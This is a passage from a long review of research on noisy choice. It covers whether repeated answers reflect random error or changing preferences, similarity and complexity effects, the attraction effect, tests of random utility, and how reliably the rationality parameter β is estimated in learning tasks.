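In *A statistical test of independence in choice data with small samples*, Birnbaum (2012) proposed another test for changing preferences. It counts how many answers differ between each pair of repetitions and calculates the variance of these counts. If a person's true preferences change partway through, repetitions from the same period agree more closely than those from different periods, so the counts vary more than they would if the answers were drawn independently.

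In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that this test and a related one by Birnbaum have unknown false-alarm rates and give results that do not replicate within the same participant. They also found that the students' answers passed an older test of independence whose properties are known. They noted that the triangle inequalities don't require independent answers, although the available statistical test does. In *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, Birnbaum (2013) replied that Cha and colleagues had conceded that methods based on choice proportions give the wrong diagnosis in his hypothetical examples.

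The two sides largely agree about transitivity, since Birnbaum also sees very little evidence for the cycles that Tversky described. They disagree about whether repeated answers are independent, which matters more for models of noise. Passing a test of independence is weak evidence against slow drift in preferences unless the test could have detected such drift. In several experiments, answers given closer together in time agreed more often, but drift, memory or practice could each explain this.

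### Kidney allocation over two weeks

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, looked for changes over several days, using a larger version of the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues. They invited people to five sessions, up to three days apart. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including child dependents, years of life gained, past violent crimes and time on the waiting list. Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed all the attention checks. The results cover the 404 of these who completed at least three sessions, of whom only 132 completed all five.

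Six of the cases appeared twice in every session, so each person saw each one six to ten times. In two of these cases, one feature favoured one patient and seven favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Average response instability, defined as one minus response stability, ranged from 6% to 20% across the six cases and was lower for the two cases with the fewest trade-offs. If everyone were equally stable, instability of 6% and 20% would correspond to reversal rates of about 11% and 32%.

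The study by Keswani and colleagues also tests graded noise better than the one by Boerstler and colleagues. They used each person's answers to the non-repeated cases to estimate how far apart that person would rate the two patients in a repeated case. Stability was about four percentage points higher for each extra unit of log-odds between the patients. People also gave less stable answers if they took longer or spread their attention over more features.

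Graded noise is random, and it predicts more reversals on difficult cases. The association between instability and difficulty therefore supports the graded-noise account, although Keswani and colleagues conclude from these associations that instability is not just random noise.

The researchers looked for changes in how people decide by comparing models fitted to different sessions with the same person, as Boerstler and colleagues had done, but they corrected for chance agreement. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12). A fixed rule with constant noise would not have produced this decline, so it is modest evidence that the way people decide does change.

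### Simplified rules and erratic ones

Keswani and colleagues sorted people into four groups by splitting them at the median on two measures, how stable their answers to the repeated cases were and how closely their session models agreed. For each session, they also estimated how much weight a person gave each patient feature and how widely that weight was spread across the features. Someone who decides almost entirely by years of life gained has a simpler rule than someone who balances all eight features.

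| Answers to repeated cases | Session models | People | How the rule changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Agree | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Disagree | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
| Unstable | Agree | 55 | Stayed complex, with little change |
| Unstable | Disagree | 153 | Stayed complex, and the weights shifted |

People with stable answers tended to rely more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. Their rules may have become simpler because they were tired, or because making the choices helped them work out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that how an AI system should learn from these people depends on the reason. It should probably ignore the effect of fatigue but follow a considered change of view.

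The 153 people with unstable answers and disagreeing models appear to have changed their rules most. Among them, the measure of shifting weights correlated with session number (0.74). But this measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can never fall, and random errors in estimating a fixed rule would also make it grow. A person with a low β would have both unstable answers and poorly estimated models, so many of these 153 people could simply be noisier than the others. Keswani and colleagues accept that random responding is a possible explanation.

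Models trained to predict individual people's choices did worse for this group. One common method uses a neural network to score each patient and compares the scores as in the Bradley–Terry model. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the 147 people who were stable on both measures. The difference was five points for a language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, but that model predicted individual choices less accurately for all four groups.

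Noise alone makes a person harder to predict, so a high error rate doesn't show that their preferences changed. A rising error rate is better evidence. When the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones, its error rate for the 153 least stable people rose with the number of questions between training and test. This trend was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, but fell just short of significance for the second. Changing rules would produce this trend, but so would increasingly careless answers.

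### Designs that separate noise from change

Asking a question once in each of two sessions cannot distinguish noisy choices from changing preferences, however many people take part. Someone with a constant 80% chance of choosing A will choose A twice 64% of the time and switch 32% of the time. The same percentages hold for someone who makes no errors but whose preference varies independently between sessions, with an 80% chance of favoring A in each.

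Asking the question twice in each of two sessions can separate them, provided that true preferences stay fixed within a session. Let r be the reversal rate within a session and R the rate between sessions. If a person's true preference changes between the sessions with probability c, then

R = r + c(1 − 2r)

Two answers differ with probability r if the true preference stays the same, and with probability 1 − r if it changes. If 18% of answers reverse within sessions (r) and 24% reverse between them, the probability c that the true preference changes between sessions is about 9%. For a person with a constant 80% chance of choosing A, both reversal rates are 32% and c is zero. For a person who draws a new preference each session, with an 80% chance of preferring A, r is zero and c is 32%.

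Keswani and colleagues repeated cases in the way this calculation requires, but their stability measure pools answers from within and between sessions. Memory could also make r too low, in which case the calculation would overestimate how often preferences change.

More sessions, at varied intervals, would help show what kind of change occurs. If a person's preferences fluctuate with their mood around a stable average, R should be about the same after two days as after ten, provided the mood of the first session has passed within two days. If preferences drift, R should keep rising with the interval. A lasting change of mind should appear as a run of one answer followed by a run of the other.

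Researchers can also ask several related questions in each session. Someone who is bolder in one session should take more risks across all its questions, while independent errors would affect each question separately. Even then, choices alone would not show why the person had become bolder, or whether they would endorse the change on reflection. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices.

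## How similarity, complexity and other options change the noise

Experiments contradict the Boltzmann formula's assumption that noise depends only on the utility gap. People choose more consistently between options that are easy to compare feature by feature, and adding an option can change how they choose between the others. Some of these results rule out only the Luce rule, but one rules out every random utility model.

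### Similar options are easier to compare

In 1969, Amos Tversky and Edward Russo reported an experiment in which prison inmates in Michigan picked the larger of two rectangles. Junnan He and Paulo Natenzon reproduce the results for three of the rectangles. Two had equal areas but different shapes, and when the inmates compared them, they chose each half the time. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates picked it 85% of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67% of the time against the other.

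In a Fechner model, two options that are chosen equally often when paired have equal utility, so people should choose a third option over each of them equally often. The log-odds were 1.73 for the similar pair and 0.71 for the dissimilar pair, as if β were about two and a half times higher when the shapes matched.

In an example from the statistician L. J. Savage, a child cannot decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper then brings out a second bicycle, identical to the first except for a bell. The child would always choose the bicycle with the bell over the plain one, but still hesitates between the one with the bell and the pony. According to a Fechner model, however, a bell that settles the choice between the bicycles should also settle the choice between the better bicycle and the pony.

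Halff's moderate utility model avoids this prediction by dividing the utility gap by the distance d between the options:

P(A over B) = F((u_A − u_B) / d(A, B))

The bell adds little utility, but the two bicycles are so close together that the ratio is large. He and Natenzon proved that, for choices between pairs, the model has exactly one testable implication, which they call moderate transitivity. If someone chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the model requires them to choose A over C more than 60% of the time. A Fechner model requires more than 80%. The inmates' choices satisfy moderate transitivity but not the Fechner model's stronger condition.

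Tversky and Russo's pooled data could look the same even if each inmate followed a Fechner model exactly. This could happen if half the inmates overestimated one of the shapes and the other half underestimated it. An experiment by Soltani, De Martino and Camerer, which He and Natenzon also describe, is less open to this objection. The researchers adjusted a safer and a riskier lottery for each of 21 students until the student was about equally likely to choose either. When a third lottery dominated the safer one, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time, but over the riskier one only 78% of the time.

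### Measuring the difficulty of a trade-off

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, propose calculating the distance by converting the difference on each attribute into utility and adding up the sizes of these differences, ignoring which option each one favours. Dividing the overall utility gap by this total gives a ratio between 0 and 1. The ratio is 1 when one option dominates the other, because the better option has no disadvantages to offset its advantages.

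Shubatt and Yang illustrate the idea with phone plans. Suppose a customer uses 11.35 gigabytes a month and has a plan that costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte. The customer would save $11.30 a month by switching either to a plan at $11 plus $3.45 per gigabyte or to one at $32 plus $1.60 per gigabyte. The $11 plan costs 5 cents more in fixed fees and saves $11.35 on data, so the ratio of the net saving to the sum of the two differences is 0.99. The $32 plan costs $21.05 more in fixed fees and saves $32.35 on data, so the ratio is 0.21. A Fechner model predicts the same number of mistakes in both comparisons, but Shubatt and Yang predict many more with the $32 plan.

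To test this, they asked people to choose plans for a fictional customer whose data use was known, so the exact value of each option was known too. They paid some participants according to how much money they saved. Each participant made 50 choices, and ten of the problems came up twice. Participants reversed their choices about 5% of the time when one plan nearly dominated the other, and more than four times as often when the ratio was lowest. Controlling for the difference in value did not change this relationship.

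Working out the cheapest phone plan is partly arithmetic, though, and people may make different mistakes when weighing what they want. Shubatt and Yang found a similar rise, from about 5% to about 20%, in choices between real payments at different dates. In choices between lotteries, the reversal rate rose from 16% to nearly 30%. The lottery data come from an experiment that repeated each question immediately, so memory could have lowered these rates and deliberate switching could have raised them.

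This theory also explains why the Zurich students hardly ever chose 98 points over 103. Both sums are certain, so the larger dominates the smaller and the ratio is 1 however small the difference. The few mistakes people still make in such cases are trembles, which Shubatt and Yang model with a separate parameter.

### How much complexity raises error

In *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, Enke and Shubatt (2023) measured what makes lotteries hard to compare. They showed 1,148 people a total of 2,220 problems and asked which lottery had the highest average payout, with a possible $10 bonus for a correct answer. The correct answer does not depend on a person's taste for risk, so the researchers could not mistake that taste for an error. The average error rate was 27%.

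The best predictor of errors was what Enke and Shubatt call excess dissimilarity. This is the average size of the difference between two lotteries' payouts, lined up from worst to best, minus the difference between their average payouts. An 80% chance of $20 and a 70% chance of $21 have an excess dissimilarity of $1.40. Replacing the 70% chance of $21 with a 21% chance of $70 leaves the average payouts unchanged but raises the excess dissimilarity to $21. Errors were also more common when lotteries had more possible outcomes, larger payouts or possible losses.

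Enke and Shubatt combined these features into an index of complexity and applied it to about a million ordinary lottery choices. From the least to the most complex problems, the share of people who gave mixed answers over five consecutive repeats rose by 35 percentage points, and the share of choices for the lottery with the lower average payout rose by 39 points. The index includes the difference in average payout, but controlling for that difference barely changed the results. The index explained at least 1.8 times as much of the variation between problems in signs of error as an estimated utility gap did.

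Two of their problems show how large the effect can be. In both, a certain sum was worth about $7 more than the lottery's average payout. When the choice was between $25 for certain and a lottery that paid $18 with a 99% chance and $33 otherwise, 9% of people took the lottery. When it was between $26 for certain and a lottery that paid $8 with a 75% chance and $52 otherwise, 42% did. Some of these people may have liked the chance of a large prize, so the changes in people's repeated answers are better evidence of noise than this comparison.

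### Noise around a bet depends on the alternative

A defender of the Fechner model might reply that some options are noisier than others. Butler, Isoni and Loomes (2012) tested this version in *Testing the ‘standard’ model of stochastic choice under risk*, allowing the amount of noise to differ between lotteries but keeping each lottery's noise the same in every comparison.

In one experiment, 138 students chose between each of two bets and two series of increasingly attractive alternatives. The long shot offered a 25% chance of £40. The safer bet offered £10, with a 90% chance of winning for half the students and a 65% chance for the rest. One series of alternatives was certain sums of £4, £6, £8 and £10, and the other was a 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% chance of £60. The students made every comparison at least three times.

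As the alternative improves, people choose the bet less often, and more noise makes this decline more gradual. If the noise comes from the bet itself, the bet with the more gradual decline against certain sums should also have the more gradual decline against chances of £60. The students' choices did not fit this prediction. The long shot seemed noisier than the safer bets when the alternatives were certain sums, but less noisy when they were chances of £60.

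Three repeats are too few to trace a curve for each student, so Butler and colleagues compared choices at two points on each series. Of the 69 students offered the 90% bet, 50 showed the same reversal as the group and nine showed the opposite one. For the 65% bet, the figures were 51 and ten. Majorities this large are very unlikely to arise by chance.

The result fits the idea that similar options are easier to compare, since a safer bet resembles a certain sum and a long shot resembles a chance of £60. Changing preferences could also explain it. Suppose a person's risk aversion ω, as defined in the previous section, varies between −0.5 and 0.5. The table shows the certain sum, and the chance of £60, that this person would find just as good as each bet.

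| Bet | Equivalent certain sum | Equivalent chance of £60 |
|---|---|---|
| 65% chance of £10 | £4.20 to £7.50 | 4% to 27% |
| 25% chance of £40 | £2.50 to £15.90 | 14% to 20% |

The long shot has the wider range in money but the narrower range in chances of £60, so it would appear noisier in the money series and less noisy in the other. Butler and colleagues simulated a random preference model of this kind, and it reproduced both patterns. A model by Pavlo Blavatskyy, which compares each lottery with the best lottery that both dominate, also reproduced them. Wilcox's rescaling of utility reproduced only the pattern for sure sums of money. The simulations used parameters chosen for illustration, so they do not show which of the successful models is right.

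Pan (2022), in *Empirical tests of stochastic binary choice models*, also tested Fechner models with repeated choices between pairs. Pan rejects the hypothesis that people choose an option more often the more strongly they prefer it. The data instead supported rules in which choice probability is a "scalable" function of the two utilities. Under such a rule, an option usually becomes more likely to be chosen as its own utility rises and less likely as the other's rises, but the probability need not depend only on the difference between the two. If choices depended only on the two utilities, similarity would have no effect, so Pan's conclusion departs less from the Fechner model than the results on similarity do.

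### Debreu's objection to the Luce rule

Similarity causes a different problem when there are more than two options. In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu imagined a person who chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. A second recording of the same symphony, with a different conductor, then becomes available, and the person likes it exactly as much as the first.

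A second Beethoven recording should mainly compete with the first, leaving Debussy at about 60% and each Beethoven recording at about 20%. But the Luce rule keeps the odds between any two options fixed, so Debussy stays at 3 to 2 against each Beethoven recording, and its probability falls to 3/7, or 43%. The rule therefore predicts that a person who preferred Debussy would now choose Beethoven 57% of the time, just because the shop stocked another version.

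Yellott's drinks menu example avoided this problem because it copied every drink the same number of times. When a menu has near-copies of only one option, independent errors give that option more chances to have the highest utility, and the Boltzmann formula has the same flaw.

Random utility models can avoid the flaw by letting errors be correlated. If the person is in the mood for Beethoven, both recordings of the symphony become more attractive. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the second recording beats Debussy only when the first does too, so Debussy is still chosen 60% of the time.

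McFadden's nested logit model, published in 1978, does this by sorting options into groups, or nests. Errors are independent between nests but correlated within them, and a parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how much they differ within a nest. In Debreu's example, with both Beethoven recordings in one nest,

P(Debussy) = 3 / (3 + 2 × 2^λ)

| λ | Debussy | Each Beethoven recording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (independent errors) | 43% | 29% |
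| 0.5 | 51% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 21% |
| Close to 0 | 60% | 20% |

Correlated errors also explain why similar options are easier to compare. He and Natenzon point out that in nested logit, λ is the distance between two options in the same nest. Suppose one Beethoven recording has a utility 0.2 higher than the other. A person choosing between the two picks it 55% of the time if λ is 1 and 88% of the time if λ is 0.1.

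Thurstone's full law already allowed for this through its correlation term r. If two options are 0.74 dispersions apart, the higher-valued one is chosen 70% of the time when r is zero, as in Case V, but 95% of the time when r is 0.9. The rectangles and Debreu's recordings are therefore evidence against independent errors of equal size, not against random utility in general.

### The attraction effect

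Correlated errors cannot explain every effect of the menu on choice. In a random utility model, adding an option can never make another option more likely to be chosen, a condition called regularity. Whenever A has the highest utility among A, B and C, it also has a higher utility than B, so a person cannot choose A more often from all three than from A and B alone.

*The physics of (ir)rational choice* (2019) describes an experiment by Itamar Simonson and Tversky that violated the Luce rule. One group chose between $6 and a nice pen, and 36% took the pen. Another group could also choose a less attractive pen. Only 2% took it, but the share who took the nice pen rose to 46%. Under the Luce rule, that share should have fallen slightly, to about 35%.

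This is an example of the attraction effect, in which adding a decoy that is worse than one option, but not clearly worse than the other, makes the first option more popular. The experiment compared different groups of people, but if the groups were alike, disagreement between people cannot explain the result. If everyone's choices satisfied regularity, the group averages would too.

Shubatt and Yang's model explains the decoy effect as a response to difficult comparisons. Someone who cannot compare a pen with $6, but can see that the pen is better than another pen, has some evidence that it is worth more than the $6 and so becomes more likely to choose it. If three values are independent draws from the same distribution and the first is higher than the second, the first has a two-thirds chance of being higher than the third. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes*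 (2026) offers another explanation, in which people rank the options on each attribute and the decoy changes the ranks. For example, a decoy that falls between the other two options on one attribute pushes the lower of them from second place to third.

Researchers have found the attraction effect in many settings. *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* lists choices between lotteries, consumer products and movements, as well as choices by animals and slime mould. But *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2022) cites three groups of researchers whose work since 2014 has cast doubt on how widely the effect applies. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) found no effect in choices among lotteries with three possible outcomes. It suggests that the extra outcomes made it harder to notice that one lottery dominated the decoy.

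Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*, varied how they displayed the options. They found a robust effect across conditions, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether the information appeared as numbers or graphics. In a registered report, the journal reviews the plan before the researchers collect data, which makes selective reporting less likely. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) found the effect consistently with star shapes, but not with shapes that lacked a clear asymmetry in how the decoy related to the two options. The effect therefore seems real but conditional, and most likely to appear when people can easily see which option beats the decoy.

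How researchers measure the effect also matters. Suppose a person chooses A and B equally often, and when a decoy is added they choose A 48% of the time, B 42% and the decoy 10%. They now choose A more often than B, which violates the Luce rule, but A's own share has fallen, so regularity still holds. Only a rise in A's own share would count against random utility. Katsimpokis, Fontanesi and Rieskamp (2022), in *A robust Bayesian test for identifying context effects in multiattribute decision-making*, also identify statistical pitfalls in a common measure of such effects.

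### Testing random utility directly

Regularity is only one consequence of random utility, and choices among four or more options can satisfy it but still contradict every random utility model. *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, by McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues, tested all the consequences at once, separately for each person. The experiment used five lotteries based on those in Tversky's 1969 experiment. These lotteries form 26 menus of two or more, and each of 141 people chose six times from every menu, with 40 other questions mixed in. At the end, each person played one of their chosen lotteries for real money.

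The test uses a set of inequalities that Block and Marschak introduced in 1960. Falmagne proved in 1978 that choice probabilities satisfy all of them if and only if some random utility model could have produced those probabilities. Each inequality requires the probability of some pattern of rankings to be zero or more. With three options, for example, the probability that A ranks last is

1 − P(A from A and B) − P(A from A and C) + P(A from all three)

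Suppose someone chooses A over B 80% of the time and A over C 70% of the time, but chooses A from all three only 40% of the time. The formula gives −10%, which is impossible. B beats A 20% of the time and C beats A 30% of the time, so at least one of them beats A at most 50% of the time. A random utility model therefore requires this person to choose A from all three at least half the time. Their choices also violate regularity. Under regularity, B can take at most 20% of the choices from all three and C at most 30%, but together B and C take 60%.

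With three options, any choice probabilities that satisfy regularity also satisfy the inequalities, but with four, some do not. Suppose someone chooses A over B half the time, and still chooses A half the time when either C or D is added. In a random utility model, this means that whenever A has a higher utility than B, it also has a higher utility than C and D, so the person must still choose A half the time when both are added. A drop to 40% would satisfy regularity but not random utility.

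Six choices per menu give only rough estimates of the choice probabilities. McCausland and colleagues therefore calculated a Bayes factor for each person, which compares how well two models predict the same data. One model allowed only probabilities that satisfied the inequalities, and the other allowed any.

| Evidence from each person's choices | People |
|---|---|
| Favours random utility by more than 2.7 to 1 | 22 |
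| Favours random utility by less than 2.7 to 1 | 93 |
| Against random utility by less than 2.7 to 1 | 17 |
| Against random utility by between 2.7 and 20 to 1 | 5 |
| Against random utility by more than 50 to 1 | 4 |

The data favoured random utility for 115 of the 141 people, but for most of them the evidence was inconclusive. This method could not provide strong support for random utility. Under the unrestricted model, random utility already had about a 6% chance of holding before any choices were observed, so even perfect agreement could favour it by only about 17 to 1. Evidence against it had no such limit. In the combined data, the most plausible share of people whose choices satisfied random utility was between 80% and 96%, or roughly 113 to 135 people.

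The calculation assumes that repeated choices are independent draws with constant probabilities. A separate test rejected this assumption at the 5% level for 12 people, compared with about seven expected by chance. A change in someone's preferences partway through would be unlikely to make them fail the random utility test, because a mixture of random utility models is still a random utility model. Passing therefore does not show whether a person had noisy utilities or changing preferences. It is also no evidence for the Luce rule, which is much more restrictive.

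The choice of lotteries also limits the result. A higher chance of winning always came with a smaller prize, so none of the five lotteries dominated another, and none could serve as the kind of decoy that produces the attraction effect. People who passed the test might still violate random utility when a menu contains such a decoy.

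## Whether the rationality parameter is a stable property of a person

When researchers estimate the rationality parameter β twice on the same task, people with higher estimates than others the first time tend to have higher estimates the second time. But a person's β in one task poorly predicts their β in another, and it also changes with practice and with how much else the model includes. It is therefore better to treat β as a summary of what the model leaves out than as a trait of the person.

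### Estimating β from choices between slot machines

Psychologists, who usually call β the inverse temperature, often estimate it from tasks in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines. Players do not know at first how much each machine pays, so the researcher has to model learning as well as choice. Schaaf, Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Test–retest reliability of reinforcement learning parameters*, use a standard model in which the learned value Q of a machine changes after each payout r from it:

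Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α(r(t) − Q(t))

Here α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the latest payout moves the learned value. The Boltzmann formula then converts the learned values into choice probabilities, with Q in place of utility.

The researcher looks for the values of α and β that best explain a person's whole sequence of choices. This is difficult because a high β can make up for a low learning rate. Suppose both machines start with a value of zero, a win is worth 1, and the player has tried only machine A. The table shows the chance of choosing A next for a slow learner with a high β and for a fast learner with a low β.

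| Results from A so far | α = 0.2, β = 5 | α = 0.5, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One win | 73% | 73% |
| Two wins | 86% | 82% |
| Two wins, then nothing | 81% | 68% |

After one win, only the product of α and β matters, and it is 1 for both players. Later choices help separate the two numbers, but these tasks usually have only about 200 choices, so an overestimate of α often comes with an underestimate of β.

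As with utility, researchers can estimate only the product of β and the scale of the payouts from choices, so recording each win as 100 points instead of 1 makes the fitted β 100 times smaller. Some researchers fix β at 1 and estimate a "reward sensitivity" that multiplies every payout. The two versions make exactly the same predictions, although "reward sensitivity" sounds like a measure of how much a person cares about winning rather than how noisily they choose.

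*Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research* reports a possible example of this trade-off. People's estimated sensitivity to rewards and punishments almost tripled between the first session and a session three days later, while their estimated learning rate for rewards fell. They may have changed how they played, but errors that raise one estimate and lower the other could also contribute.

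### Testing the same people twice

Researchers usually report the reliability of β as an intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from lasting differences between people. When people are tested twice, it is 1 if each person's two estimates are the same, and about 0 if the first estimate gives no information about the second.

Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 healthy adults twice, two weeks apart. In one task, people chose between a certain amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes, and the researchers adjusted the amounts to each person's point of indifference. The reliability of β was 0.80 (95% confidence interval 0.64 to 0.89). In the other task, people made 200 choices among four slot machines whose chances of winning and losing kept changing.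 The reliability of reward sensitivity, which plays the role of β in this task, was only 0.52 (0.26 to 0.70), and that of the lapse rate was 0.01.

Part of the high figure for gambles may come from stable attitudes to risk. Mkrtchian and colleagues estimated β together with risk aversion, which changes the scale of utility and so affects β. Risk aversion was reliable (0.78).

Mkrtchian and colleagues also used each person's first-session estimates to predict their choices in the second session. For gambles, the model gave an average probability of 68% to the options people chose, compared with 50% for guessing. It predicted these choices better with a person's own estimates than with the group average. For slot machines, the average probability was 42%, compared with 25% for guessing, but a person's own estimates did not predict choices significantly better than the group average.

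Other studies of learning tasks have found similar or lower reliability. *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments* reports a reliability of 0.34 for reward sensitivity in a game that people played many times. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) retested 115 people on five tasks after two weeks. The average reliability was 0.43 across all the parameters in their models, not just those resembling β.

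These figures are higher when researchers fit both sessions in a single model that also estimates the correlation between them. The average in Pike and colleagues' study rose to 0.64, and Mkrtchian and colleagues' figures rose to 0.91 for gambles and 0.68 for slot machines. Such a model accounts for the uncertainty in each person's estimates, so it measures how stable the underlying quantity is. The lower figures are more relevant to anyone using a single estimate of β to describe a person.

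### Poor estimation or real change

Low reliability could mean that β changed or that the researchers measured it badly. Schaaf and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by simulating people whose parameters never changed. These simulated people did the same tasks as the real ones, so any difference between each simulated person's two estimates had to come from chance and imperfect fitting.

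The real participants were tested twice, five weeks apart. In one task, 69 people made 160 choices, each between two pictures that led to wins or losses. In the other, 47 people made 250 choices between two shapes, and the better shape changed from time to time. The table gives the reliability of β in a model with separate learning rates for gains and losses. Hierarchical fitting uses the whole group's results to pull extreme individual estimates toward the group average.

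| Task | Real people, each fitted alone | Real people, hierarchical fitting | Simulated stable people, hierarchical fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of pictures | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Changing shapes | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The fitting method makes a large difference, since an analyst who fitted each person alone would have concluded that β was almost entirely unstable. Better fitting raised the reliabilities, but they stayed well below those for the simulated people. Dividing the real reliabilities by the simulated ones gives a rough estimate of the correlation between people's true β in the two sessions, about 0.5 for pictures and 0.7 for shapes. These estimates are imprecise because a reliability of 0.42 in a sample of 69 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.6.

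Schaaf and colleagues concluded that people's learning parameters did vary between sessions. But the simulated people followed the model exactly, which real people probably don't. For example, some may stop learning halfway through and stick with one picture. This would make their β harder to estimate than the simulated people's, so the comparison probably overstates how much people changed. In the picture task, β was about as reliable as people's ratings of their own hunger (0.37) and much less reliable than their personality scores (0.67 to 0.93).

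Two sessions also cannot show what kind of change occurred. In *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (2024), Schurr, Reznik and colleagues tested 90 people on seven tasks every week for 12 weeks. The reliability of the 19 parameters ranged from 0.49 to 0.99, compared with nearly 1 for simulated people with fixed parameters. Their method pulls each person's weekly estimates towards that person's own average, which may make people look more stable than they are. When they used a simpler method that ignored which sessions came from the same person, most of the reliabilities fell below 0.5.

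In one of the seven tasks, people learned when to press a key and when to hold back. Its model multiplied wins and losses by an "effective size", which affects choices in much the same way as β. This parameter had a reliability of 0.99, yet it rose with practice, and practice accounted for about half of its estimated variation over time. People's ranking on the parameter stayed almost the same while their choices came to depend more on wins and losses. A person's β from last month may therefore be out of date even when its reliability is high.

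### The same person in different tasks

If β were a general trait, people who chose noisily in one task should also do so in others. Eckstein, Master and colleagues tested this in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context* (2022). Their 291 participants, aged 8 to 30, did three learning tasks in one session. In the butterfly task, they learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. In the box task, they looked for a gold coin in one of two boxes, and the correct box sometimes switched. In the button task, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture.

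The average noise, 1/β, was 0.095 in the butterfly task (β ≈ 10.5) and 0.33 in the box task (β ≈ 3). Noise differed more between the tasks than between people within each task. Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the frequent switches in the box task called for more exploration. The trade-off with the learning rate may also have contributed, since the average learning rate from wins was 0.22 for butterflies and 0.77 for boxes. Multiplying each rate by its β gives about 2.3 in both cases, so in the basic model a first win would have about the same effect on the next choice in either task.

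People who chose more noisily than others in one task tended to do so in some of the other tasks. After allowing for age, noise in the butterfly task predicted noise in the box task (standardised coefficient 0.28) and the button task (0.19). Noise in the box task and noise in the button task, which had the least in common, did not predict each other (0.04). Simulated people with the same parameters in every task showed significantly stronger links for two of the three pairs, so estimation error cannot fully explain why the links were weak in real people. But noise fell in a similar way from childhood to early adulthood in all three tasks, which suggests that β partly reflects something general about the person.

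Pike and colleagues found a similar pattern among 548 adults. Of the parameters they expected to match across tasks, only those resembling β were related. The strongest correlation between two tasks was 0.23, or 0.35 (0.26 to 0.43) when they fitted both tasks in one model. At 0.35, a person one standard deviation above average in one task would be only about a third of a standard deviation above average in the other. The 0.35 figure probably overstates the usual link, because they chose the most closely related pair for the joint model.

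### Imprecise learning

The standard model assumes that people update values without error and that all the noise enters when they choose. But people may also update values imprecisely, perhaps because they misremember a payout or give it too much weight. The model can include this as a random error in each update:

Q(t + 1) = Q(t) + α(r(t) − Q(t)) + ε(t)

Suppose a player always picks the slot machine with the higher learned value, but random errors in learning distort those values. A researcher who reconstructs the values from the payouts alone finds that the player sometimes picks the machine with the lower reconstructed value. A model without learning noise can explain these choices only by lowering the rationality parameter β, even though the player chose without noise.

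The order of a person's choices helps distinguish noise in their learned values from noise in the choice itself. With a learning rate of 0.2, 80% of an error in their estimate of a machine's value remains after that machine's next payout, and 64% after the second. Someone who overrates a machine therefore tends to keep choosing it. An error in the choice itself affects later choices only through the payout it leads to.

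Neuroscientists fitted a model with noise in both learning and choice, and attributed most choices of the lower-valued option to imprecise learning rather than exploration. They also found that brain activity and pupil dilation predicted how much people's updates varied from trial to trial, which supports the idea that the errors arise during learning.

Noise in learning and noise in choice can change in opposite directions. *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* reports that in a condition with more unexpected uncertainty, people learned more precisely but chose more variably. A single β could hide both changes, because more precise learning would raise it and more variable choice would lower it.

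### Deliberate exploration

People also choose a machine that looks worse to learn more about it, which lowers the fitted β if the model includes only immediate payouts. Suppose a player has a β of 0.2 per point and values information about the less familiar machine at 10 points. One machine pays 10 points more on average than the other, and each is equally likely to be the less familiar one. The player chooses the better machine 98% of the time when it is less familiar and 50% of the time when it is more familiar, or 74% overall. Fitting a model without familiarity to these choices gives a β of about 0.11, even though the player's actual β is still 0.2.

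People may also explore by choosing more randomly. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, studied this with a game in which 65 people first saw four payouts from two machines and then made either one or six choices. Exploring is more useful with six choices because players can use what they learn in later choices. Even when people had seen two payouts from each machine, so that neither offered more information, they picked the one with the lower average more often if they had six choices. The same person in the same session therefore had a lower β when there was more reason to explore.

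Some of this apparent noise could be a consistent response to something the model leaves out, such as the order of the payouts. To test this, Wang and Wilson secretly repeated each set of four payouts several minutes later. A consistent response would produce the same choice both times, while independent noise would reverse the choice at a rate of 2p(1 − p). The actual reversal rate fell between zero and this prediction. Wang and Wilson estimated that consistent responses to the payouts accounted for at least 14% of the variability (4.9% to 28.8%), leaving up to 86% for random noise. In simulations, their method underestimated the size of the consistent part by about a third, and correcting for this would raise its share to roughly a quarter.

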